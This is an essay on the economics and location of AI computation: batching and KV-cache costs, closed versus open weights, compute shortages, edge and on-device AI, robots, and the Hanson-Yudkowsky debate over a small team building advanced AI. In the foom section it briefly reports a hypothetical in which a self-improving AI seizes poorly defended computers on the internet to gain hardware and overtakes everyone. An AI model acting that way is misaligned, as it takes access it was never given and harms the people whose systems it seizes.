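Long conversations are the most important limit on how much users gain by sharing a model. The model stores intermediate results for every earlier token in the KV cache and reads them all again to produce the next token. Users can share the weights but not these stored results, because every conversation is different. Erdil's example is Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion weights that fill 244 gigabytes at 16 bits each. A conversation of 100,000 tokens adds 36 gigabytes, so in a batch of more than about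 seven such conversations, the chips spend more time reading stored results than weights.

Serving one person alone requires reading 280 gigabytes per token. In a very large batch, that person's share of the weights shrinks towards zero, but the 36 gigabytes for the conversation remain, so sharing can reduce the reading by a factor of eight at most. Erdil calculates that just reading the conversation would cost $6.06 per million tokens on H100 chips that rent for $2 an hour.

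Newer designs need less memory per token of conversation. DeepSeek-V3 needs only about a sixth as much, but it does more arithmetic. A full rack of 72 Rubin chips has 20.7 terabytes of memory. With DeepSeek-V3 loaded at 4 bits per weight, the rack would have room for about 3,400 conversations of 100,000 tokens, or 47 per chip. That is a tenth of the batch size from the simple formula.

DeepSeek-V3 also illustrates a complication that favours large services. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it divides many of its weights into groups called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. One person's token therefore needs little reading. But different people's tokens use different experts, and together they soon need nearly all of them. If each token uses one expert in 32, and the choices are random, then:

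share of experts read = 1 − (31/32)^(batch size)

Serving one user requires reading 3 per cent of the experts, serving 32 together requires reading 64 per cent, and serving 100 requires reading 96 per cent. Batching the first 32 users therefore saves little, because each user's share of the reading falls by only about a third. The savings become large once the batch already reads almost all the experts, because further users then add arithmetic but hardly any reading. If a model has 20 times as many weights in total as it uses for one token, the best batch size in the simple formula rises from 456 to roughly 9,000, and only a service with a great many customers can fill batches that large.

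Big models also need several chips, which must exchange results. Erdil estimates that they do this about four times per layer, and that each exchange takes at least 6.8 microseconds. For a model with 80 layers, these delays add up to 2.2 milliseconds per token. That limits each user to about 460 tokens per second however many chips the company adds, unless it can produce several tokens in one pass.

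Traffic between chips also grows with the batch. Erdil found that batches of 127 and 80 best balanced speed against price for two of Meta's models on H100 chips, while the simple formula gives about 300. For short conversations, a realistic estimate is that sharing makes reading the weights around a hundred times cheaper, with a somewhat smaller saving after counting the extra communication.

A single user can recover part of the loss through speculative decoding. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so one reading of the weights can yield several tokens. Erdil finds that if the large model accepts 80 per cent of the predictions, output at the same cost rises by 66 per cent for a model with 70 billion weights and doubles for one with 405 billion. Processing prompts is also efficient, because the model has all the words at the start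 and can process them together. Even a home card with one user can therefore keep its circuits busy while reading a long document.

### Selling answers and keeping the weights

Efficiency explains why many people share a chip, but not why they can rent some models only from the developer and its partners. Any company with enough customers could run large batches if it had the weights. Developers prevent this by keeping their weights secret, and prices suggest that doing so is profitable.

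Anyone with suitable chips can sell access to an open-weight model. Erdil compared his cost estimates with what hosting companies charged in 2024 for two open-weight models from Meta, and the leading host's price appeared to be less than twice the cost of renting the chips. That margin leaves little to pay for training, and the host does not have to give any of it to the developer. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) likewise expect competition to generally keep the price of open-weight models close to the cost of the hardware.

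They also found signs that closed models had been sold at a larger margin than open-weight ones. The price of reaching a given test score fell by a factor of five to ten each year, slightly faster when they included closed models than for open-weight models alone. In one middle range of ability, closed models suddenly became much cheaper while open-weight models did not. They suspect that competition forced the price down, which could happen only if sellers had been charging well above cost. This is indirect evidence that developers kept models closed to earn larger margins, but it is consistent with the size of their training bills.

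The comparison with a public utility is misleading for rented AI. Maria Lindh's article on the history of the metaphor argues that people have repeatedly used it to narrow public discussion of information technology. Electricity is the same whoever generates it, so a customer who changes supplier can keep every appliance. A business that has built its software around one company's closed model can't buy that model from a competitor, and another model may behave differently. AI customers also rent the program itself, while McCarthy's subscribers would have run their own programs on a rented machine.

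Hosting also lets the developer change a model for everyone at once. Kuffner saw this as a benefit for robots, since a correction to a shared map would reach all of them immediately. The developer can also repair a fault, block a customer or retire a model, and a government can regulate the host. But someone who has downloaded the weights can keep using the old version for as long as the hardware lasts.

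Old models disappear from the market. Gundlach and colleagues noticed that the lowest price of some models occasionally rose, generally because the cheapest hosts had stopped offering them. Customers of an open-weight model can then pay a more expensive host or set up their own server, but they lose access to a closed model when its developer withdraws it.

### More customers than chips

Demand for rented AI is growing faster than the capacity to supply it. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla and Emberson (2026) estimated how many tokens the world's chips could produce. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), supply was growing three- to fourfold a year and demand about tenfold. The two are difficult to compare directly, but at those rates demand would gain on supply by a factor of about three every year. That can't continue for long, because people can't use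 more tokens than the chips produce, so either prices will rise or sellers will ration access.

AI providers have begun to ration access. The podcast SuperDataScience reports that Anthropic introduced weekly limits in August 2025, after a small number of customers had kept its model running around the clock. GitHub temporarily stopped accepting new Copilot subscribers. These limits don't apply to people who run models on their own graphics cards at home. McCarthy's comparison with the telephone system did not suggest this disadvantage of renting.

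Suppliers are spending heavily to catch up. Epoch AI projected in June that the largest cloud companies would invest $770 billion in 2026, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity this year, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, Epoch AI estimates, while the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025. Better chips also help. NVIDIA advertises a tenfold lower cost per token for Rubin than for its predecessor, based on its own comparison on one model.

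Cheaper tokens have not reduced the total bill, because customers use more of them. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the latest models on a standard test stayed level or rose, even as the price of achieving any given score fell. The newer models were larger and reasoned longer before answering. NVIDIA estimates that agents use up to 15 times as many tokens as older applications.

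Inference's share of all AI computing is less certain. *Inference drives two-thirds of AI workloads, changing chip deployment* (Knight, 2026) takes the figure in its title from Positron AI, which sells inference chips and has an interest in a high number. Anthropic's spending in 2025 suggests a lower share, about 40 per cent. The figures could both be right, since many companies run models without training any, and Anthropic's share may have changed since 2025.

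Chip sellers are also placing inference in smaller buildings. Positron says it can have a prefabricated data centre producing tokens 90 to 120 days after an operator has land and power. *AI data centers delays push inference chips into existing sites* (Anthony, 2026) reports that Positron's competitor SambaNova sells air-cooled racks that fit into existing sites of telephone companies and other operators, because new AI data centres take too long to build. Both companies are describing their own products, but the arithmetic supports them. A batch needs one chip or a few racks, and different batches never have to exchange data, so a company can spread inference over many ordinary buildings and still get most of the savings from sharing.

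## Personal machines, phones and robots

A company that can spread inference over many ordinary buildings could in principle also run it on customers' own laptops, phones, cars and robots. Moravec expected this in 1998, and investors and market analysts predicted something similar in the late 2010s. As these forecasters said, developers now train models centrally and copy them many times, but most of the copies run in data centres.

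### Copies from the factory

Moravec's scheme began with the observation that a manufacturer can copy one robot's learning into all the others, whereas each animal has to learn for itself. Software companies already worked this way. Developers spent months or years training the speech and text recognition programs of the 1990s, but each customer's copy came already trained. In 1992 a group at Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated Sphinx II, a program trained on hundreds of hours of speech from thousands of volunteers. After this training, it could understand any English speaker, using a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of special circuits.

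He expected the robot factory to distil its training data into "efficient programs and arrays of settings", which is a fair description of a neural network's weights.

How well his thousandfold ratio between the factory's computer and the robot's has held up depends on which machine runs the copy. xAI's Colossus had 200,000 chips in March 2025, and one copy of a large model takes perhaps a few dozen, so the training machine was several thousand times larger. Compared with a thousand-dollar graphics card at 16-bit precision, it was about a million times faster:

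200,000 chips × 10^15 operations per second ÷ (1.1 to 2.3 × 10^14) = 0.9 to 1.8 million

A training machine of that size can produce models far too big to run on the card. In Moravec's scheme, the customer got the best program the factory could make, but a household today gets a smaller one. His robots also had to carry their own copies, while a chatbot's customers can share one copy over a network at a much lower cost.

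### Predictions that computing would leave the cloud

Edge computing means processing data on or near the device that collects it. Peter Levine, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, predicted in *The End of Cloud Computing* (2019) that edge computing would replace the centralised cloud. The text is a transcript of an earlier talk. The transcript dates the talk to 2017, but the firm's list *16ish listicles and videos from 2016* already includes it.

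He arrived at the forecast through a thought experiment in which he removed something popular and asked what might replace it. He considered phones first, rejected the idea as a "cul-de-sac", and turned to cars, drones and robots. He called a self-driving car "a data center on wheels" because it had to interpret its surroundings at once and could not send a picture of a stop sign to the cloud and wait for an answer. He expected the cloud to become "a training center" that would collect the important data, learn from it and send the results back to the devices.

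This is close to Moravec's scheme, with the cloud as the factory. Levine also said that the cloud would not completely disappear, so his title was stronger than his forecast. But he did predict that a "sensor data explosion will kill the cloud", because networks could not carry so much data. By his figures, a self-driving car generates about 10 gigabytes per mile. At 60 miles per hour, that is:

10 gigabytes per minute × 8 bits per byte ÷ 60 seconds = 1.3 gigabits per second

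A typical home connection can upload less than a twentieth of that, so he was right that cars would have to process most of their data themselves. Language models, by contrast, need a great deal of computation but send and receive very little data. A chatbot that writes 112 tokens per second, at about four characters each, sends some 3,600 bits per second. A home modem of 1997 could have carried nine such conversations at once. The AI products that attracted the most customers could therefore run on distant computers and reach users easily over the existing network.

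Levine's numbers for the devices were loose. In the talk, he described a circuit board from a luxury car that had about 100 processors, and said a self-driving car might contain 100 to 200 such boards, or at least 10,000 processors. Business Insider's *The next multi-billion dollar tech market was quietly born this year* quotes him as saying "200+ CPUs". He also imagined trillions of connected devices. One common estimate was 50 billion by 2020, and the market research firm Gartner later forecast that the number would triple between 2020 and 2030. Even if both were right, there would be 150 billion devices in 2030, well short of trillions.

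Gartner made the most widely repeated forecast about edge computing. *Will 75% of Data Processing Happen at the Edge?* (2019) reports that Gartner estimated companies created and processed around 10 per cent of their data outside a traditional data centre or cloud, and predicted that the share would reach 75 per cent by 2025. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, repeated the prediction in *Connecting the Future*.

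Other versions had different dates and wording. *High Performance Computing for Geospatial Applications* (2019) cites a working group of the US communications regulator that expected the same rise from 10 to 75 per cent by 2022. CIO Dive reported a Gartner analyst's forecast that more than half of company data would be "processed or created" outside these central sites by 2022. The word "or" makes this forecast much easier to fulfil, since a photograph taken in a factory and analysed in the cloud would count. The same analyst said that edge and cloud computing needed each other and so were not competitors.

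Gartner later lowered its forecast. Kerlink's *Predicts 2022* quotes an estimate of more than 50 per cent by 2025, but this is a share of the data that companies manage, whereas the earlier forecast counted the data they generate. ZEDEDA's *Gartner®: Market Guide for Edge Computing Platforms* gives more than two-thirds by 2028. The change in definition prevents an exact comparison, but the later forecast suggests that Gartner did not think the share had reached 75 per cent in 2025.

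The original forecast measured data, so it would be poor evidence about AI even if it had come true. One video camera produces more data than thousands of people typing questions. ZEDEDA's summary includes a more relevant figure from Gartner, that 10 per cent of enterprises used AI at the edge in 2025. Gartner expects more than two-thirds to do so by 2029. Kerlink and ZEDEDA both sell edge technology, so they had a reason to publicise optimistic numbers.

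### Neural networks in phones and laptops

Phones, which Levine had dismissed, got special circuits for neural networks soon afterwards. Apple and Huawei both announced chips with them in September 2017. Apple's circuits could perform 600 billion operations per second, and the iPhone X used them to recognise its owner's face. Phones now run many small models for dictation, translation and improving photographs. These tasks suit a phone because they are frequent and short, and often involve private data.

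Phones can also run small language models. In 2024 Apple introduced one with about 3 billion weights that runs on the device, while servers in Apple's data centres handle harder requests. At 4 bits per weight, a model of that size takes 1.5 gigabytes, which fits in the iPhone 16 Pro's 8 gigabytes of memory, but a model ten times larger would take 15 gigabytes and would not fit.

PC makers began a similar campaign in 2024 with the "AI PC", a computer with a neural processing unit (NPU), which runs neural networks using little power. Microsoft used the name Copilot+ PC for machines with at least 16 gigabytes of memory and an NPU that could perform at least 40 trillion operations per second.

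In September, Bowden (2026) reported in *Microsoft backs away from Copilot PC branding as OEMs abandon the label* that Microsoft no longer calls its new Surface computers Copilot+ PCs, though they still support all the features. The chipmaker Qualcomm confirmed the change, according to TechSpot's *Nobody wanted an "AI PC," so Microsoft stopped calling it that* (2026). In November, Dell's head of marketing for business PCs, Jon Siegal, conceded that the launch two years before may have been a little early, but he thought new features had now brought the idea closer to reality, according to 新浪网's *AI PC吹了两年！戴尔终于承认：当初确实卖得太早了* (2026).

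*Intel's AI PCs are selling* (Hsiao, 2026) describes growing sales of Intel's AI PCs in a shrinking market, where memory shortages have discouraged buyers. *Could now finally be a good time to buy an AI PC?* (Hale, 2026) reports that more buyers see these computers as an alternative to cloud computing. But sales are weak evidence of local AI use, because someone replacing an old laptop may get an NPU without wanting one, and can still use a model in a data centre. The memory shortage is also a bad sign for local AI, since memory limits the size of the model a laptop can run.

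### How far behind a home machine is

Epoch AI found in August 2025 that a home computer with one top gaming card, such as the RTX 5090, could run open-weight models that matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The RTX 5090 cost just under $2,500 at the time.

Epoch AI's data includes an example of this lag. The 29 July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3 30B, a model that can run on a home computer, scored 53 on an index that combines several tests. OpenAI's o1, a leading system when it came out almost eight months earlier, on 5 December 2024, had scored 52. GPT-5, the leading system that OpenAI released about a week after the Qwen model, scored 69.

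Epoch AI warned that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the real lag may be somewhat longer. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, supports this for open-weight models in general. It found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones, which developers can't tune their models for. If the same four-month difference applied to models on a gaming card, they would be 10 to 16 months behind.

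The best open-weight models of any size are closer to the frontier. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that they had been an average of four months behind since January. The average gap on its index of ability was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research on the subject, gives longer lags for some skills. The best open-weight model was 6 to 7 months behind in cybersecurity, and open-weight models were about 7 months behind on a test of understanding photographs of furniture assembly.

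The most recent estimate of the lag between closed and open-weight models is about three months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score. On 3 December, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A model's lag on this measure grows by one day every day, so Kimi was 64 days behind when its developer published the weights on 4 November. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

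By these figures, the largest open-weight models are too big to run on a home computer. The table shows how much memory some well-known open-weight models need at 4 bits per weight, and how many 32-gigabyte gaming graphics cards would hold them. It leaves out the extra memory needed for conversations.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Memory | Gaming cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba | 32 billion | 16 GB | 1 |
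| GPT-OSS-120B | OpenAI | 120 billion | 60 GB | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 671 billion | 336 GB | 11 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 1.1 trillion | 550 GB | 18 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 44 |

Forty-four cards would cost about $110,000 at 2025 prices and could draw 25 kilowatts. An owner could instead keep the weights on a fast drive and read them as needed. Ergo uses about 55 billion of its weights for each token, or 27.5 gigabytes. A fast home drive reads about 14 gigabytes per second, so each token would take roughly two seconds, and a 500-token answer would take about a quarter of an hour. Keeping some weights in memory would speed this up, but not enough for normal conversation.

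Home machines are also gaining memory more slowly than the largest open-weight models are growing. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) calculates that the memory of local AI hardware grew about 126-fold between 2012 and 2025, doubling every 22 months. The largest leading open-weight models grew from 405 billion weights in July 2024 to 2.8 trillion in July 2026, doubling about every 9 months. Small models keep improving, so a gaming card can do more each year, but it holds a shrinking fraction of the best open-weight model.

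Most users of the largest open-weight models therefore rent them. Moonshot had to stop accepting subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it had too few chips to serve them, according to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026). Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, expected hosting companies to offer the model once the weights were public, which would let Moonshot reach customers through "extra compute capacity that other people have invested in". One such host, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). That is twice what OpenAI's service for programmers handled in late March.

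### What people could run locally

Saad-Falcon and colleagues make the strongest quantitative case for moving AI back to personal machines. They point out that computing moved from mainframes to personal computers once PCs could meet their users' needs within the power limits of a personal device, not because PCs had become faster. They argue that language models may be nearing a similar point.

To test this, they gave about a million questions to more than 20 models that use at most 20 billion weights per token. Half were real questions from ChatGPT users, and nearly all the rest were reasoning problems. The best local model satisfactorily answered 23.2 per cent of them in 2023, 48.7 per cent in 2024 and 71.3 per cent in 2025. If a perfect selector sent each question to the local model that answered it best, the share would be 88.7 per cent.

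That last figure overstates what a user would get, because nobody knows in advance which model will be right. The paper acknowledges that choosing the best of more than 20 answers helps the local models. On multiple-choice tests, this effect can be very large. If 20 programs each guessed at random among ten options, the chance that at least one would be right is:

1 − 0.9^20 = 88 per cent

Real models don't guess at random, and these tests made up only a small part of the questions. Still, 71.3 per cent is the fairer figure because it is for a single model that a person could install, GPT-OSS-120B. It ran on an Apple computer with 128 gigabytes of memory, eight times the minimum for a Copilot+ PC. Qwen3-8B, which would fit on an ordinary AI PC, averaged 57.5 per cent across the four sets of questions.

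The standard for a satisfactory answer was also fairly low. For the ChatGPT questions, another AI compared the local model's answer with one from Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, and counted a tie as a success. The best local model passed 88.9 per cent of these comparisons but solved only 64.9 per cent of the general reasoning problems. The main results cover questions without follow-ups, whereas a coding agent may take hundreds of actions, and an early mistake can spoil later steps.

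These results measure what local models could do. The paper does not measure how many people run a model at home, but it reports that cloud models handle most queries. If local models can answer most ordinary questions, quality can't be the only reason most people still send them to a data centre. Most people don't own a computer with 128 gigabytes of memory, and opening a website is easier than installing a model.

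Privacy is the clearest advantage of running a model locally, because prompts need never leave the owner's machine. Speed is a weaker one. At the theoretical rates in the last section, a home card would take 4.5 seconds to write 500 tokens, while a shared data-centre chip would take about 0.4 seconds, plus perhaps 0.1 for the network. A local model can still respond first if the answer is only a few tokens long.

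The cost depends mainly on whether the user already owns the hardware. At 112 tokens per second and 575 watts, an RTX 5090 needs 1.4 kilowatt-hours to write a million tokens, or about 25 cents of electricity at typical American prices. Someone who bought the card for games pays nothing more. For someone who bought it only for AI and used it one hour a day for three years, the purchase price would add:

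$2,500 ÷ (1,095 hours × 403,200 tokens per hour) = $5.66 per million tokens

Running the same model locally doesn't save energy. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that Nvidia's B200, a data-centre chip, produced 1.6 to 2.3 times as many correct answers per unit of energy as Apple's M4 Max when each served one user. Processing requests in batches of 64 improved the cloud results by a further factor of 11 to 20. If the two effects multiply, the server is roughly 18 to 46 times as efficient.

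The same paper nevertheless calculates that combining local and cloud models could reduce energy use by 64 per cent, computation by 62 per cent and cost by 59 per cent. In this simulation, a program with 80 per cent accuracy sends each question to either a small local model or a large one in the cloud. The paper attributes the saving mainly to using smaller models for easy questions. A cloud company could do the same on its own servers, where it could also run the small models in batches. The calculation therefore supports using small models more strongly than it supports running them on personal machines.

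People with demanding work still have a reason to pay for the best model. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on their own tests, yet they preferred Fable for daily work, citing the better software around it and the limits of benchmarks. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, describes a market in which open models make a task much cheaper once they can do it, while the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. Home computers can therefore take over tasks that needed the best models last year without attracting the users who spend the most on AI.

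### Cars and robots

Machines that move can't rely on a distant model for everything. A car travelling at 60 miles per hour covers 2.7 metres during an internet delay of 100 milliseconds. That is far less than in Levine's example, where the car runs over ten people before the cloud replies, but the connection could also fail altogether in a tunnel. Waymo and Tesla both run their driving software in the car. Waymo's cars can send remote staff a request for advice about a confusing scene, but the onboard software continues to drive.

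Self-driving cars are the best example of what Moravec and Levine described. A company trains a model in a data centre, copies it into thousands of vehicles and uses data from the road to train the next version. The computer that Tesla began installing in 2019 was rated at 1.44 × 10^14 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, slightly above Moravec's figure for the human brain. The computer could not do most of what a human can, and the car's driver still had to watch the road.

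Recent robots divide the work by how fast each part must run. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, announced in March 2025, used a large model in a data centre that responded within 160 milliseconds. A smaller program on the robot converted the model's output into 50 movement commands per second. A month earlier, the robot company Figure had put both parts in its humanoid. A model with 7 billion weights interpreted the scene and the instructions 7 to 9 times a second, while a network with 80 million weights adjusted the body 200 times a second.

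In June 2025 Google also released a version that ran entirely on the robot, for places with a poor or no connection. An on-board model has to be small because it shares a battery with the motors. Moravec had estimated that a robot would need 1,000 MIPS for a coarse three-dimensional sense of its surroundings and 10,000 MIPS to find objects in clutter, both far below his figure for a whole mind. Today, perception and balance still need little enough computing to run on board, while a data centre can handle slower work such as planning how to tidy a room.

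Robots may be able to do more of this planning themselves as their computers improve. ZEDEDA's *Gartner® Predicts 2026* relays a forecast that the computing capacity of devices like these will rise fivefold between 2026 and 2029 without using more power. Capacity would then double every 15 or 16 months, whereas the 32-bit speed of gaming cards has doubled roughly every four years since 2009. Using lower-precision numbers could provide part of the increase. But the forecast covers only computing capacity, and a robot that could run a model with 7 billion weights in 2026 would also need five times the memory and bandwidth to run one with 35 billion at the same speed.

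## A small team with one ordinary computer

A much more efficient algorithm could let a robot run a much more capable model on the same chip. Some forecasters expected the discovery of such an algorithm to be the decisive step towards advanced AI. They thought a few people who understood intelligence well enough could build it on hardware they already owned, without a government's budget or a company's data centre.

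### The basement and the city

The best-known version of this forecast comes from a debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, and the economist Robin Hanson. They argued on a blog in 2008 and in person in 2011, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects both exchanges. They used "foom" to mean an AI improving itself so fast that it overtakes everyone else. They disagreed about whether this could happen inside a single project, and mentioned hardware mostly to support their answers.

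Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement combining published research with some insights of its own to build an AI that could reprogram itself. He borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" to describe this. He guessed that about ten more major insights would be enough. He was not very worried about governments, because he doubted that anyone could solve the problem just by adding more people or computers.

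His remarks about hardware varied more than the phrase suggests. In a December 2008 comment, he wrote that he suspected a mind roughly as formidable as a human's could run on a desktop computer of the time, or "maybe even a desktop computer from 1996". He called this a rough guess with "no real numbers behind it". In a post that month, he imagined an AI running on a cluster of a thousand processors. In 2011 he spoke of a prototype on a single 2-gigahertz processor, but also of a program that would need a large computing cluster. He expected the AI to be invented in the basement but then to run on as much hardware as it could get, perhaps by taking over poorly defended computers on the internet or renting more computing from a cloud company.

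Hanson expected many AI developers with paying customers, common standards and shared parts. He thought a system's content, meaning its specific knowledge and skills, mattered far more than its architecture, or basic design. Similarly, a better-planned city in the desert would not attract many New Yorkers, because a city's value comes mostly from the people and businesses already there. In AI too, he wrote, "Loners who start all over from scratch rarely beat established groups". The basement team's computer would be "not really much better than anybody else's computer in a basement", so the team's whole advantage would have to come from architecture. Even twenty insights, each doubling the system's effectiveness, would multiply it only about a millionfold (2^20), which he considered far too little to overtake the world.

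Hanson wrote in 2011 that most successes in AI came when computing became cheap enough to "implement old methods more vigorously". He also warned against assuming that technology always moves closer to its users. Many people in the 1970s had expected everyone to share a few huge computers. Users preferred personal computers, although processing time on them cost more, because shared machines needed so much administration. He noted that by 2008 computing was becoming less local again.

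Hanson allowed one exception, whole-brain emulation, in which engineers scan a human brain and simulate it. A nearly correct emulation does not work at all, so the first team to get one working could suddenly pull ahead if computing was already cheap. Hanson thought emulation was the most likely route to machine intelligence, but he expected computing to still be expensive when the other parts were ready.

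### What the brain proves

The argument for a small machine starts from the human brain, which shows that general intelligence can fit in something the size of a head. The genome has to contain the instructions for building that brain, including how it learns, and the genome is not very large. A compact learning method therefore exists, and researchers might find it or a better one.

The *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate* gives Yudkowsky's estimate of how much useful information the genome holds. The genome has about 3 billion letters at 2 bits each, or 750 megabytes. He thought at least 90 per cent of it was junk, which leaves 75 megabytes or less for the whole body. The weights of DeepSeek-V3 take up 1.3 terabytes, more than 17,000 times as much.

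Comparing the genome to a model's weights is misleading, because weights store what a model has already learned, while the genome describes a brain that has yet to learn anything. The genome is more like the program that trains the model, which is also small but can take 100,000 chips months to run. The genome's size limits the length of the instructions, but not how much computing it takes to carry them out. A short method may also be hard to find. A reader of the transcript objected that one megabyte containing 1,000 deep insights would be much harder to understand than a far larger file made up of ten insights and a list of parts.

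The claim about computing depends on estimates of the brain's speed. Over a 20-year childhood, the brain would perform about 6 × 10^22 operations at Moravec's estimate and 1.6 × 10^26 at Bostrom's upper bound. Grok 4's training took 8,000 times the lower figure but only about three times the higher one. The low estimates would therefore have to be right for the brain to be strong evidence that another method could use far less computing than current ones. Neither figure includes the computing that went into evolving the brain.

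Yudkowsky also expected savings because he thought the brain had to use wasteful workarounds for its slowness. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a processor runs through billions of steps. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, an engineer's reply to his later writing, disputes this. A chip that does one thing at a time leaves most of its circuits idle, and the most successful AI programs run on graphics chips that do many things at once, as the brain does. The reply also argues that evolution reached similar designs in several separate lineages, so it probably would have found a radically better one if one existed. That argument is reasonable for designs evolution could reach, but weaker for designs only an engineer could build.

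Yudkowsky later went further than he had in the debate. Steven Byrnes, a researcher on the safety of brain-like AI, quotes him in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). Yudkowsky thought that human efforts might eventually level off at "AGI on a home computer from 1995", where AGI means artificial general intelligence, an AI with a human's range of abilities. He did not know whether getting close to that would take a hundred years or a thousand. This is a guess about the ultimate limit of efficiency, so it doesn't support the idea that the first AGI will run on an old PC.

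He also thought that a superintelligence could probably fit a human-equivalent mind on a 286, a chip from 1982. Byrnes knew of no written justification for either claim. He thought the 286 was probably too slow even to process a live video feed, and that its 16 megabytes of memory could not hold enough knowledge about the world.

### Language models took another route

In 2008 Yudkowsky listed several ways in which people convinced themselves that they could build AI without understanding intelligence. The first was to calculate the brain's operations per second, raise enough venture capital to buy a supercomputer of that speed, and run the best available neural networks on it. This is close to what the leading companies did, although they used far more computing than his example required. AlexNet was trained on only two gaming graphics cards, but later gains have come with very large training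 runs. Yudkowsky has since acknowledged that deep learning improved faster than he would have expected from the view he defended against Hanson.

Hanson's forecast was more accurate about resources. He told Yudkowsky that AI would have to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage", and language models do this by training on text that people wrote. Several companies are also within months of one another, with no single project far ahead.

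But Hanson had also called it "pure fantasy" to create human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture. He preferred the approach of Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense facts by hand. Language models use one general design and learn from largely unprocessed text. The same model can translate, write programs and do mathematics, which fits Yudkowsky's view that humanlike skill in one field would bring skill in others. The trade in parts that Hanson expected exists only in a limited form. Developers share software and published methods, but each of the largest companies trains its own weights and usually keeps them secret.

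The computing needed for a fixed result has fallen steadily, which offers some support for the small machine. In the exchange that Byrnes quotes, the AI researcher Richard Ngo cited OpenAI's estimate of a 44-fold improvement in seven years. The estimate was for training a network to match AlexNet, and it works out as:

44^(1/7) = 1.72 times less computing each year

A home graphics card that sustained 10^14 operations per second would perform about 3.2 × 10^21 in a year, so it would need roughly 160,000 years to repeat Grok 4's training. If the computation required fell by a factor of 1.72 each year, the training would fit into one year after about 22 years, or after about 11 years if it fell by a factor of three. Faster cards would shorten these times, but the small memories of home cards would lengthen them. The calculation assumes that a trend measured for one image classifier applies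 to a large language model.

Even if the trend holds, it only lets a home machine reproduce an old result. Companies can use the same improvements on much larger machines, so the most advanced systems keep improving in the meantime. A gradual fall in the computing needed also fits Hanson's picture of many small innovations better than it fits a sudden discovery in a basement. Such a discovery is still possible, because the trend only covers methods people have already found.

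### Byrnes and the gaming card

Byrnes makes the strongest current case that one ordinary computer could be enough. In 2023 he gave a 75 per cent probability that a single gaming PC with an RTX 4090, then Nvidia's best home graphics card, would be enough to run a human-level AI at human speed. His standard for "human-level" was the mathematician John von Neumann's ability to produce new science. But the estimate assumes that somebody already knows how to build such an AI and has spent a few years making it efficient.

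Byrnes started from Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, which estimated that 10^13 to 10^15 signals pass through the brain's synapses per second and allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for each, giving a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Byrnes lowered the top signal rate to 10^14 and counted 1 FLOP per signal, so his figure is at most 10^14 FLOP/s, the same as Moravec's. He thought a program that used the brain's methods without imitating individual neurons might need perhaps 100 times less, though he said he was giving that factor without justification. The median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for a less demanding standard of human-level AI, about 3,000 times Byrnes's 10^14.

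Memory is the more surprising part of his estimate. Moravec's assumption of one byte per synapse had put the brain's memory far beyond any home card. Byrnes argues that what a brain has learned comes to no more than about 100 billion bits once the redundancy is removed:

10^11 bits ÷ 8 = 12.5 gigabytes

The amount of memory Byrnes estimates would fit in the RTX 4090's 24 gigabytes. If he is right, home hardware already has enough memory, though it seemed to fall short by Moravec's estimate. But nobody has measured how much information a brain stores, and Byrnes describes all his numbers as rough estimates.

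*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) extended the claim to training. Byrnes expects human-level AI to need about one gaming card, "not just for inference, but even for training from scratch". This would take a new kind of algorithm, because he does not think language models will ever reach that level. In his view, they imitate human text and make up for a missing "simple(ish) core of intelligence" with enormous amounts of computing and engineering. His evidence for the core is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which consists of about 100 million similar units and learns everything from vision to company management. No one knows how it works. Once a system based on the new algorithm does anything impressive, he expects that 0 to 30 person-years of further work would make it superintelligent.

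Byrnes also expects such training to take perhaps a couple of weeks, which is hard to reconcile with a single card unless the brain needs far less computing than 10^14 operations per second. At that speed, one card would take 20 years to perform the computation of a 20-year childhood, and finishing in two weeks would take about 520 cards. With his hundredfold reduction, about five would be enough. His prediction therefore depends heavily on that reduction, which he did not justify.

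He replies to comparisons with current training runs that performance can depend on computing power in quite different ways for different algorithms. He cites a 2020 study in which transformers, the design behind today's language models, followed a different curve from an older kind of network. The history of the transformer supports both sides. Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues introduced it in 2017, after training their largest version for three and a half days on one machine with eight graphics chips. A small team with one computer had found a decisive algorithm. But the team worked mostly at Google and published the design, and the transformer's most impressive results came after companies had trained it on thousands of chips.

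### Experiments and larger machines

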